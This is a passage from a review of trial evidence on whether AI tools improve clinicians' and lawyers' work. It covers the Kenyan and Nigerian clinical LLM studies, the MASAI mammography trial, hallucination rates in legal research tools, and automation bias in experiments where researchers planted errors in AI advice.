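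The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. In the earlier quality study, raters found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without AI, but only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Many infections clear up whatever the clinician prescribes, so most such errors do not lead to a failure within two weeks. If AI reduced treatment failures by the same 13% as it reduced treatment errors, failures would fall from 20 per 1,000 patients to about 17. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall to 10. By a standard calculation, with the same allowance for differences between officers, detecting the smaller fall would take about 134,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, gave NPR a similar figure of 139,000 for a meaningful difference.

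Two weeks is also too short to see some of the benefits. A clinician who notices high blood pressure may prevent a stroke ten years later, but only if the patient keeps taking the medication.

The notes may also have improved more than the care. AI Consult let officers copy its suggestions into the record, so the panel was probably grading some of GPT-4o's wording. When Agweyu and colleagues looked at specific decisions, they mostly found no difference. Among patients with a fever of at least 38°C, 76% received antibiotics when officers had AI Consult and 79% when they didn't. The rates of new hypertension diagnoses, incorrect malaria prescriptions and malnutrition diagnoses in children were also similar. Spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the LLM. The 4 cents doesn't include building the system or training staff to use it.

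Patients' own reports and choices can also be a misleading measure of the quality of care. In the quality study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medication later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medication. A patient with a viral infection may be satisfied with an antibiotic and go elsewhere if the clinician refuses to prescribe one. A tool that discourages unnecessary antibiotics could therefore improve care while making these outcomes look worse.

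### What happened after red alerts

AI advice can help only if clinicians act on it. The trial's panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which AI Consult had raised a red alert, and rated about 92% of the tool's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Yet the officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of the officers' decisions about the advice unjustified.

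If the panel was right, this is under-reliance on a large scale, and most of it probably came from officers who followed only part of the advice. Officers rejected the advice completely in 232 cases, but the panel considered 716 decisions unjustified. Even if the panel objected to every complete rejection and every case of full compliance, it must also have objected to at least half of the cases of partial compliance.

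However, the panel worked from the record, while the officer saw the patient in person. In the survey for the quality study, one clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient could not keep anything down. Others wanted the tool to consider which drugs were available locally. An officer may have a good reason for departing from safe advice but not record it.

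Korom and colleagues considered two deaths during the quality study potentially preventable if clinicians had seen and followed AI Consult's alerts. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the software had raised several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. This was early in the rollout, when alerts did not always appear reliably, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. In the comparison group, where alerts were hidden from clinicians, a young adult with chest pain died after the software had flagged the need for a closer heart and lung examination.

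A green result is only weak evidence that the treatment was right. Physician raters found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the software's final treatment check was green, compared with 68% where it was red. The colours reflect the quality of care, but the software misses many problems.

### What doctors who saw the same patients thought

In both Kenyan studies, the physicians who graded care worked from the written record and had never met the patients. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a study at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers with a three-year diploma examined 660 patients. The worker wrote a care plan for each patient, then revised it after receiving feedback from an LLM. A physician at the clinic independently examined the same patient and provided the actual treatment.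 Later, the physician rated both the original and revised plans without being told which had used AI.

The study could not measure whether AI changed patients' health, because they received only the physician's treatment. It did include two checks that a review of notes lacks: the physicians had met the patients, and the researchers offered patients with relevant symptoms laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia.

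After seeing the AI feedback, the health workers changed the prescription for 54% of patients and the diagnosis for 41%. After 95% of consultations, they said the LLM had helped them provide better care. The physicians, however, saw very little improvement. They found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the feedback lowered that share by 0.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The share of plans that left out a needed medication fell by 2.5 points from 38%. Tests with little clinical use rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients. These ratings come from 450 patients seen after the researchers corrected a software fault that had always shown physicians the unassisted plan first.

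The laboratory results were mixed. With AI feedback, health workers ordered 30 fewer malaria tests, nearly all of them for patients who turned out not to have malaria. In one case, the LLM advised confirming malaria with a test before treating it, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug. The feedback also led to 27 extra tests for anaemia, only one of which was positive. Of the 49 patients who had anaemia, health workers would have tested four under their original plans and five under their revised ones. The 15 extra tests for urinary infection also found only one case. These tests cost about 50 cents each, so the extra ones might be worthwhile, but the LLM was not good at identifying who needed them.

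Academic physicians who had only the notes saw more benefit from the AI feedback than the on-site physicians did. They reviewed 59 cases, chosen because the on-site physicians had rated the original plan as very harmful or had seen a large difference between the two plans. The academic physicians found errors in 63% of the original plans, and AI feedback cut that by 16 percentage points. For the same patients, the on-site physicians saw a fall of under 4 points, which was not statistically significant. Much of the disagreement was about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, which the academic physicians gave the revised plans more credit for treating. The academic physicians had more training and may have had a better sense of the long-term risk, or the on-site physicians may have known that a particular patient was unlikely to keep taking the medication.

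However, the health workers in this study were only slightly better than chance at choosing which AI suggestions to accept. The LLM suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. About 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest had no clear effect. Health workers accepted about a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those brought the plan closer. Incomplete notes were only part of the problem, because when Abaluck and colleagues gave the LLM the physician's description of each patient instead of the health worker's, its advice about tests improved but many of its suggestions would still have moved the plan further from the physician's.

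Agreement with the physician is an imperfect standard, however, because the physicians themselves ordered the anaemia test for only four of the 49 patients who had anaemia. Still, the contrast between Penda's figure of 92% safe advice and the roughly even split in Kano is a reason to be cautious about relying on reviews of notes, since advice can look sensible to someone reading the record and be of little use to the patient.

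### Breast cancer screening

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

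*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and that their reading workload fell by 44%. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, 1.5% in each group had a false alarm.

Finding more cancers is useful only if those cancers would have caused harm. One test is the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last round. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to test whether AI kept any increase in the rate below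 20%, and the upper limit of 1.18 is just inside that margin. The result does not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1, which would mean no difference.

The trial did not measure breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never have caused symptoms. Overdiagnosis exposes women to surgery and other treatment for no benefit. AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but the rate of interval cancers was only about 0.2 per 1,000 lower. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found at the next screening round or later, or never. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, but overdiagnosed cancers also count towards that figure.

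An expert panel writing in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* sees the extra cancers as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is a reasonable reading, since invasive cancers are more likely to be dangerous than those still confined to the milk ducts. But some small invasive tumours grow very slowly, and only results from later screening rounds and long-term data on deaths can settle the question.

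MASAI gave clearer results than the Kenyan trial partly because it was over ten times larger, and partly because its task suits AI better. Radiologists answer a narrow question about a standard image, and a biopsy can confirm or rule out cancer. AI has also improved detection in colonoscopy, another task of this kind. A clinical officer, however, has to ask the right questions, choose among many possible diagnoses and agree on a treatment that the patient can afford. The Swedish trial also saved work without relying on anyone to open an alert, because the AI score determined how many radiologists read each image.

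### Older models and newer evidence

Both Kenyan studies used GPT-4o, which Penda chose partly because it answered quickly. That model is now several generations old, and the Nigerian study's LLM is also dated, since the study ended in May 2025. Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a benchmark for its time rather than a fixed estimate of what such tools can do. A stronger model would probably miss fewer errors and give fewer unhelpful suggestions, but clinicians might still not act on its good advice, and it would still lack any information they left out of the notes. A capable model also doesn't automatically help doctors. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnostic scores.

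MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, which *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes as a neural network that analyses images, not an LLM. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared this version with the newer version 2.1 on past mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% with version 1.7. The share stayed at about 45% for interval cancers, which screening had missed.

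*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from the British National Health Service. The system flagged 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each scan, but raised slightly more false alarms. These percentages are lower than MASAI's partly because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and counted cancers that appeared long after the scan. When 12 hospital sites then ran the system on 9,266 new cases without letting it affect care, the images differed so much from the earlier ones that the researchers had to reset its threshold for flagging a scan.

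Two further trials also suggest that accurate software is not enough, but the available accounts are short news items from a medical AI company and carry little weight. *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (Yesil Science, 2026) reports that certified diagnostic software saved doctors time without making their diagnoses more accurate. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that tired doctors in emergency departments used an accurate AI tool less and less as their shifts went on.

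## Does AI improve lawyers' work?

AI makes many legal tasks faster, and in trials of newer tools it has also made the work better. However, nearly all the participants were law students, and the researchers graded documents, not the outcomes of clients' cases. Legal research tools still make mistakes that take effort to find, especially when they cite a real case for something the court did not say.

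### The first trial: faster work of similar quality

In the summer of 2023, 59 students at the University of Minnesota Law School took part in the first randomised trial of AI assistance in legal analysis. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, gave them four tasks typical of a junior lawyer's work. After about two hours of training videos, each student did two tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4 and two without. The researchers graded the answers without knowing which had been written with AI. A fund at the university's law school supported the study.

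| Task | Average grade without and with GPT-4 (4.0 scale) | Average minutes without and with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint for a lawsuit | 3.14 and 3.31 | 161 and 122 |
| Contract | 3.00 and 3.24 | 70 and 48 |
| Section of an employee handbook | 3.20 and 3.26 | 37 and 29 |
| Memo to a client | 2.92 and 2.85 | 244 and 216 |

Students were faster on every task with GPT-4, but only their contract grades improved by a statistically significant amount, about two thirds of the gap between a B and a B+. On the complaint and the contract, weaker students gained the most. A student who scored one point higher on another task could expect to score 0.66 points higher on the complaint without GPT-4, but only 0.16 points higher with it.

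GPT-4 may have helped least with the memo because students had to analyse four court decisions, and the version they used accepted only two or three pages of text at a time. Newer models can take in whole case files, so the trial is a poor guide to what they can do.

### Newer tools also improved quality

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer tools in autumn 2024. Vincent AI, a legal research product from vLex, used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to draw on legal sources. OpenAI's o1-preview was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. The law firms Fredrikson & Byron and Robins Kaplan funded the trial, along with the law schools of the universities of Minnesota and Michigan. OpenAI and vLex provided free access to their tools but no money.

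*The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (AEA RCT Registry, 2024) describes the trial's design, with a planned sample of 153 second- and third-year law students in three equal groups. Each student did two assignments with Vincent AI, two with o1-preview and two without AI. The groups used the tools on different assignments, so the researchers could compare all three conditions on each one. Law professors graded accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism from 1 to 7, and students reported how long they took. The researchers registered this plan more than six weeks after the trial's listed end date, so the registration offers less protection than usual against choosing an analysis to suit the results.

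Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work. They also raised productivity in five of the six tasks, by a statistically significant 50% to 130%. The preprint of *AI-Powered Lawyering* instead gave ranges of 38% to 115% for Vincent AI and 34% to 140% for o1-preview. According to Oregon State Bar's *Beyond the Hype*, which describes the March 2025 version, the five tasks were a client email, a memo for a partner, an analysis of a complaint, a motion to consolidate cases and a persuasive letter. The gains were particularly large for the letter and the complaint analysis.

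Productivity here means the quality grade divided by the minutes spent. If a student's grade rises from 4 to 5 and the time falls from 100 minutes to 80, productivity rises by 56%. The measure can favour poor work. Writing a letter graded 3 in an hour counts as more productive than writing one graded 6 in two and a half hours, though a client with a lot at stake would want the better letter. The separate finding on quality is therefore more informative than the large productivity percentages.

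Vincent AI mainly made students faster, especially the weaker ones, while o1-preview did more to deepen and clarify their analysis, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). According to the preprint, o1-preview also introduced some hallucinations, while students with Vincent AI produced about as many as students without AI. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest that combining a reasoning model with legal retrieval could bring larger improvements, but they did not test this.

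Better models probably explain part of the difference in results from the 2023 trial. But the tasks and the grading scale also changed, and the researchers warned in their registration that any comparison would have to account for the change of tasks.

### How a tool can misuse a real case

A misused real case is harder to catch than an invented one, and some errors fall in between. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes four kinds of error that the legal database Lexis plans to label when court decisions discuss them. Each takes a different amount of work to find:

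| Error | What a lawyer must do to find it |
|---|---|
| Invented citation | Look up the citation |
| Invented case name with the citation of an unrelated real case | Open the case and compare the names |
| Invented quotation from a real case | Search the decision for the words |
| Invented ruling attributed to a real case | Read the decision and understand what the court decided |

A tool that uses RAG can still invent a ruling. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) reports many examples in tools from LexisNexis and from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw.

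In one answer, Westlaw's tool wrote that a court had recognised that users owned what they created in the online game Second Life. The court had only described an announcement by the game's maker, the defendant.

Lexis+ AI made a different mistake with a rule about searching a driver's car. It explained the rule from an earlier case, *Arturo D.*, and cited *People v. Lopez* in support. *Lopez* is the decision that overturned *Arturo D.*

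Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overturned case without citing anything. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool wrote the text first, then added citations but left out those to cases Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, a feature meant to keep bad cases out of the answer instead removed their citations, which made the statements based on them harder to check.

### How often the research tools were wrong

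Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to three legal research tools in spring 2024. They had published the questions beforehand so that they could not pick ones the tools had failed. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. *Hallucination-Free*, the journal version (Magesh 2025), includes an example of a hallucination in which the answer correctly states that the Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a real case about police questioning. Correct answers with no citation were counted as incomplete.

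| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | About 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | About 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 19% | 62% | Just over one in six |

Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as rarely as Lexis+ AI, but largely because it often failed to give a complete answer. It searched only articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, not court decisions. When it answered directly, nearly half its answers contained a hallucination, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without a database, but direct answers from the two Thomson Reuters tools were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

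Westlaw's high hallucination rate is partly due to its longer answers, because one false statement was enough to count a whole answer as a hallucination. Its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. The questions were not a random sample of what lawyers ask. About a third concerned differences between jurisdictions or recent changes in the law, and 22 contained a deliberate mistake. The tools did relatively well on the questions with mistakes, so these did not inflate the error rates, but the mix of questions in an ordinary law office could still give a different result.

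The companies' claims to have solved the problem relied on a narrower meaning of hallucination. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was true in that the links led to real documents. A Thomson Reuters executive seemed to use the word only for invented cases, statutes and regulations. That is a legitimate category, but it excludes the errors a lawyer is least likely to notice. Thomson Reuters has since moved closer to the researchers' view. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026), an article by one of the company's vice presidents, argues that attributing a claim to a real but incorrect source can be more dangerous than inventing a case.

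The rates of 17% to 33% are for products from early 2024, and Lexis+ AI's answers changed even during the study. According to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?*, LexisNexis released its Protégé assistant in January 2025 and Thomson Reuters released a new CoCounsel that August. The types of error are still worth knowing, but current tools may not make them as often.

### Tests of newer tools

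Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, has run the best-known comparisons between legal tools and lawyers working without generative AI. Its first, in February 2025, tested products from four companies on seven tasks. In many of these tasks, the tools matched or beat the lawyers and were much faster, according to LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First of Its Kind Benchmark Study* (2025). The lawyers did better at editing contracts and researching company filings, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*.

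Vals AI's October 2025 study of legal research, *VLAIR*, used 200 questions from large law firms. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy made up half the score, the quality of the sources 40% and presentation 10%. Three specialised legal products and ChatGPT scored between 74% and 78%, while the lawyers who answered the questions scored 69%. ChatGPT matched the legal products' average accuracy of 80% but scored six points lower for its sources. The average score was 14 points lower on questions involving more than one jurisdiction, although ChatGPT did no worse on them.

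The lawyers' lower score does not mean that a client would have been better off with the software. The lawyers wrote shorter answers, which often lost marks for omitting something in the model answer. The test also allowed no follow-up questions, so it left out much of how lawyers do research.

The results also provide little evidence about the market leaders. Companies had to agree to take part and could withdraw before publication, so a company that expected a poor score had good reason to stay out. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not participate, and vLex withdrew, saying the test did not suit tools built for large organisations, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is a customer.

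Thomson Reuters has instead published results from its own test. Alexander reports that CoCounsel Legal completed each of 50 complex tasks in under eight minutes, while a lawyer would need an estimated six hours on average. In one task, the system read an antitrust complaint, researched the claims and possible defences, and wrote a memo for the client. Experienced attorneys preferred its work to an expert's reference answer in nearly 40% of the tasks.

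That is a strong result for a system working alone, and it suggests the tools have improved a lot since 2024. But the company chose the tasks, ran the test and sells the product. The article doesn't say how many of the remaining 60% contained a serious mistake, or how long a lawyer would need to check a memo before sending it.

### A trial with real court files

The most informative recent trial, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), measured how well people worked with an AI tool on debt cases in Los Angeles. Its timings included the time they spent checking. If a person sued over a debt does not respond, the court can order payment without a trial, which is called a default judgment. Court staff are supposed to check first that the claim meets the legal requirements. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6% of debt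 cases, and court attorneys have about four minutes to check each file, which averages 55 pages.

The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, such as a claim filed too late, and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount owed.

Their tool, the Default Assistant, uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and is designed to make checking easy. It retrieves relevant pages and prompts the model to pick out quotations and tables that bear on a requirement. Software then looks for each one in the original file and discards any it cannot find. The model then writes a recommendation from the remaining passages, and the user can click on a quotation to see it in the file. The software check prevents invented quotations, though the model can still draw the wrong conclusion from a real one.

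After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, spending at most 10 minutes on each. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without the tool. Students with the tool judged about 94% of requirements correctly, compared with 88% for the others, and took 26% less time per requirement. The gains were largest where students had to search many pages for a particular fact. For example, accuracy rose from 78% to 88% on whether the file proved the date of the last payment, which determines whether the claim is too late.

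The tool alone was right about 93% of the time, so most of the gain could have come from students accepting its recommendations. They caught most of its mistakes, but they sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that students without the tool had judged correctly.

Results for the most serious defects are less certain because there were so few. When reviewing cases that the court should have rejected, students caught the defect in eight of 11 reviews without the tool and nine of 11 with it. The tool helped much more with excessive claims, where students caught 11 of 18 without it and 17 of 18 with it. The researchers had built the tool, so an independent trial would be useful. Court staff may benefit less than students because they know the requirements better, or more because they have less time.

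This trial also helps explain when AI saves time. Confirming a payment date takes seconds once the right page is open, but finding that page can take minutes. An earlier experiment with 206 law students, which Worledge and colleagues cite, fits this pattern. AI that highlighted passages in a legal complaint cut the time needed by 30% with no measurable loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. To verify a summary, readers still have to find the evidence in the document, which highlighting helps them do.

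### What practising lawyers and their clients gain

There is much less evidence from practising lawyers. In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), experienced defenders in New Jersey put 100 queries to NotebookLM, a general-purpose RAG tool, with access to a small set of relevant briefs. They found problems in 66% of the answers, including hallucinations, missing material and a failure to address the finer points of the legal context. The test had no comparison group, and "problems" covers more than false statements, so the figure cannot be compared with the 17% to 33% from the research tools. It does show how much correction specialists may think an answer needs when a general tool has only a few documents to search.

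A field study by Colleen Chien and Miriam Kim gave AI tools to 91 legal aid workers to use in their own jobs. But it relied on the workers' own reports of their productivity, and people can feel faster without producing better work. AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) calls the productivity claim "empirically settled", citing the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues. That goes too far, because the trial's participants were students who timed themselves on assignments with no client.

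Students may gain more than experienced lawyers because they have more to learn from a competent draft, but they may also be worse at noticing what is wrong with it. A student trial therefore cannot establish how much a partner with 20 years in the field would benefit.

The time savings are also likely to shrink in practice. In the 2023 trial, students stopped the clock when they felt ready to hand their work to a supervising attorney, so the recorded times included their own editing but not the supervisor's review. For example, a memo might take a junior lawyer five hours without AI and three with it. If the AI draft cites 20 cases and the supervisor spends an extra five minutes on each to confirm what the court decided, the saving falls from two hours to 20 minutes. A single misused case that undermines the argument could outweigh the time saved.

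Clients may not pay less even if AI helps lawyers work faster. Choi and colleagues paid students a flat fee, which rewarded finishing quickly, while lawyers who bill by the hour earn more when work takes longer. The researchers expect competition and pressure from clients to limit this incentive, but their trial could not test that.

None of these studies measured whether clients won more cases, reached better settlements or avoided later disputes. In medicine, the Kenyan trial followed patients for two weeks and found no clear benefit despite better notes. A comparable legal trial would be harder, because cases can take years and many end in confidential settlements. Default judgments would be a practical place to start. A court could randomly assign files to review with or without AI, then have independent lawyers check how many people the court had wrongly ordered to pay.

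## Do clinicians notice when the AI is wrong?

Clinicians often fail to notice when the AI is wrong. When researchers planted wrong advice in test cases, doctors made many more mistakes, even if they had long experience or had taken a course in judging AI output. Clinicians also reject much correct advice, and a warning that makes them less likely to follow bad advice can make them more likely to ignore good advice. Several remedies look promising, but few trials have measured their effect on both kinds of error.

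### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

Automation bias can lead a doctor to act on wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the software did not flag it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on software security that reviews this research, calls these errors of commission and omission. A radiologist makes an error of commission by recalling a healthy woman because the AI marked a harmless shadow, and an error of omission by passing over a visible tumour because the AI left it unmarked. Errors of omission are harder to guard against because nothing on the screen prompts a second look.

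People follow wrong advice because they miss the signs of an error or assume that the system's judgement is better than their own, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts who will do this. Taking the shortcut is often sensible, since a doctor who has found a tool right 50 times in a row has little reason to spend five minutes checking the next answer, but a wrong answer usually looks just like a right one.

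Many studies have also examined under-reliance. About three quarters of them found that people distrust and override an algorithm even after being told it is more accurate, and the effect is strongest among highly trained experts, according to Medical Economics. The clinical officers at Penda Health who left most red alerts only partly resolved may be an example.

*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* measured how AI advice affected the diagnoses of doctors examining Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Correct AI advice turned a wrong first decision into a right one in 8% of cases. In 16%, examiners disregarded correct advice and reached a wrong diagnosis. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first decision even though the AI agreed with it.

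### How review can make the result worse

Hospitals usually rely on a clinician's review to catch the AI's mistakes. Whether review improves accuracy depends on three quantities. Let p now stand for the share of cases in which the AI is right. Let r be the share of those cases in which the clinician also ends up right, and w the share in which the clinician ends up right although the AI is wrong. Then:

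joint accuracy = p × r + (1 − p) × w

Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is 0.90, r is 0.95 and w is 0.40. In 1,000 cases, the AI is right 900 times, and the clinician wrongly overrules 45 of those answers. The AI is wrong 100 times, and the clinician corrects 40 of those answers. The joint accuracy is 0.895, slightly below the AI's accuracy of 0.90 alone.

Review improves accuracy only if the clinician corrects more wrong answers than they introduce. In this example, the clinician must overrule the AI in fewer than about 4.4% of the cases where it is right. If the AI were right 99% of the time and w stayed at 0.40, the limit would be only 0.4%. As a tool improves, its reviewers have to be much more selective about overruling it.

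Accuracy counts every mistake equally, however, even though some harm patients more than others. If the 40 errors the doctor corrects include missed heart attacks and the 45 the doctor introduces are mostly unnecessary blood tests, the review is worth having. The doctor's unaided accuracy matters too. A doctor who would be right 80% of the time alone does much better with this tool, even if the two together are slightly less accurate than the tool by itself.

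The formula also shows why a general warning to be careful can backfire. The three clinicians below, also invented, differ in how readily they accept advice.

| Clinician | r | w | Joint accuracy if the AI is right 90% of the time | Joint accuracy if it is right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 0.99 | 0.15 | 90.6% | 73.8% |
| Moderate | 0.95 | 0.40 | 89.5% | 78.5% |
| Suspicious | 0.92 | 0.60 | 88.8% | 82.4% |

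The suspicious clinician catches four times as many AI errors as the trusting one and gets the best results with the poorer tool, but does worse than the trusting one with the better tool. A remedy will improve results with any tool only if it helps clinicians tell good advice from bad, rather than just raising or lowering their trust in all of it.

Physicians seem to trust an LLM's answer more when it includes citations, even if the answer is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians improved from 70.8% to 82.6% accuracy with an LLM's help. When the physician was wrong and the LLM was right, the physician adopted the correct answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% with one. But when the physician was right and the LLM was wrong, the share who kept their answer fell from 92% without a citation to 35%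 with one.

On these figures, physicians shown citations give 43 more correct answers for every 100 questions that only the LLM gets right, and 57 fewer for every 100 that only the physician gets right. Citations therefore help overall if the first kind of question is at least a third more common than the second. The answers with and without citations concerned different questions, which could explain part of the gap. Still, these physicians seem to have treated a reference more often as a reason to agree than as something to check, although most medical search tools advertise their references as a safeguard.

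### What happened when researchers planted errors

The clearest demonstration of automation bias in medicine is an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to build confidence. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

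| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Joint accuracy by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column applies the formula to the 40 test images, where 70% of the suggestions were right. Only the very experienced radiologists did better than they would have by copying every suggestion, and only slightly. Even they gave the correct rating in fewer than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. The effect would probably be smaller in a real screening programme, because real systems are wrong much less often than 12 times in 40 and the radiologists knew that no patient would be harmed.

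*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that experience gave more protection. Nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel), with and without AI that sometimes raised false alarms. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the false-alarm scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% with it. The rate fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each group made only 30 such readings. An expert may recognise a harmless variation in a blood vessel at once, whereas choosing between neighbouring BI-RADS categories is partly a matter of judgement, so an AI suggestion can sway the reader more easily.

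*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of AI that looks for collapsed lungs, points out that inexperienced doctors improve most with correct advice and lose most with wrong advice. Keeping AI away from them would therefore give up much of its benefit.

Errors of omission can be just as serious. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI marks. Of the cancers the AI missed, the typical reader found 71% without the marks but only 39% with them. The study was small, and its test set contained far more AI errors than a clinic would see, but it suggests that readers treat an unmarked area as one the AI has cleared.

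Some of this comes from how people take advice in general. Sánchez also reports an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy about equally under both labels. A colleague who is confidently wrong can also mislead a doctor, but one AI system can repeat the same mistake in thousands of consultations.

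### The Pakistani trial

All but the last of those experiments involved images. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested written diagnostic advice on 44 physicians from several institutions in Pakistan. They should have been well prepared for it, having completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. In summer 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional access to ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half the physicians and planted serious errors in three of the six for the other half.

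Physicians given error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% of cases with flawed advice.

These averages cover all six cases, but the advice contained planted errors in only three. If it lowered scores only in those three, it lowered them by about 28 points. Participants didn't have to look at the advice, and only about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation may have been larger.

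The trial shows that wrong recommendations lowered accuracy even among doctors who had recently studied how LLMs go wrong. It does not show that AI made these physicians worse overall, because it had no group without AI. The physicians who received flawed advice in half their cases may still have done better than they would have alone, and real systems are wrong less often than that.

There is less evidence from real clinics, and it is mixed. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which doctors' notes did not detectably differ whether or not the doctors had the chatbot's assessment. The doctors were evidently not copying it, but we can't tell from this comparison whether they ignored useful advice or would have caught a mistake. In the Nigerian study, by contrast, health workers often accepted unhelpful suggestions.

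### Why doctors with GPT-4 scored below GPT-4 alone

The best-known evidence that doctors can fail to use good advice is now mainly of historical interest. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases in late 2023. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, such as UpToDate and Google. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

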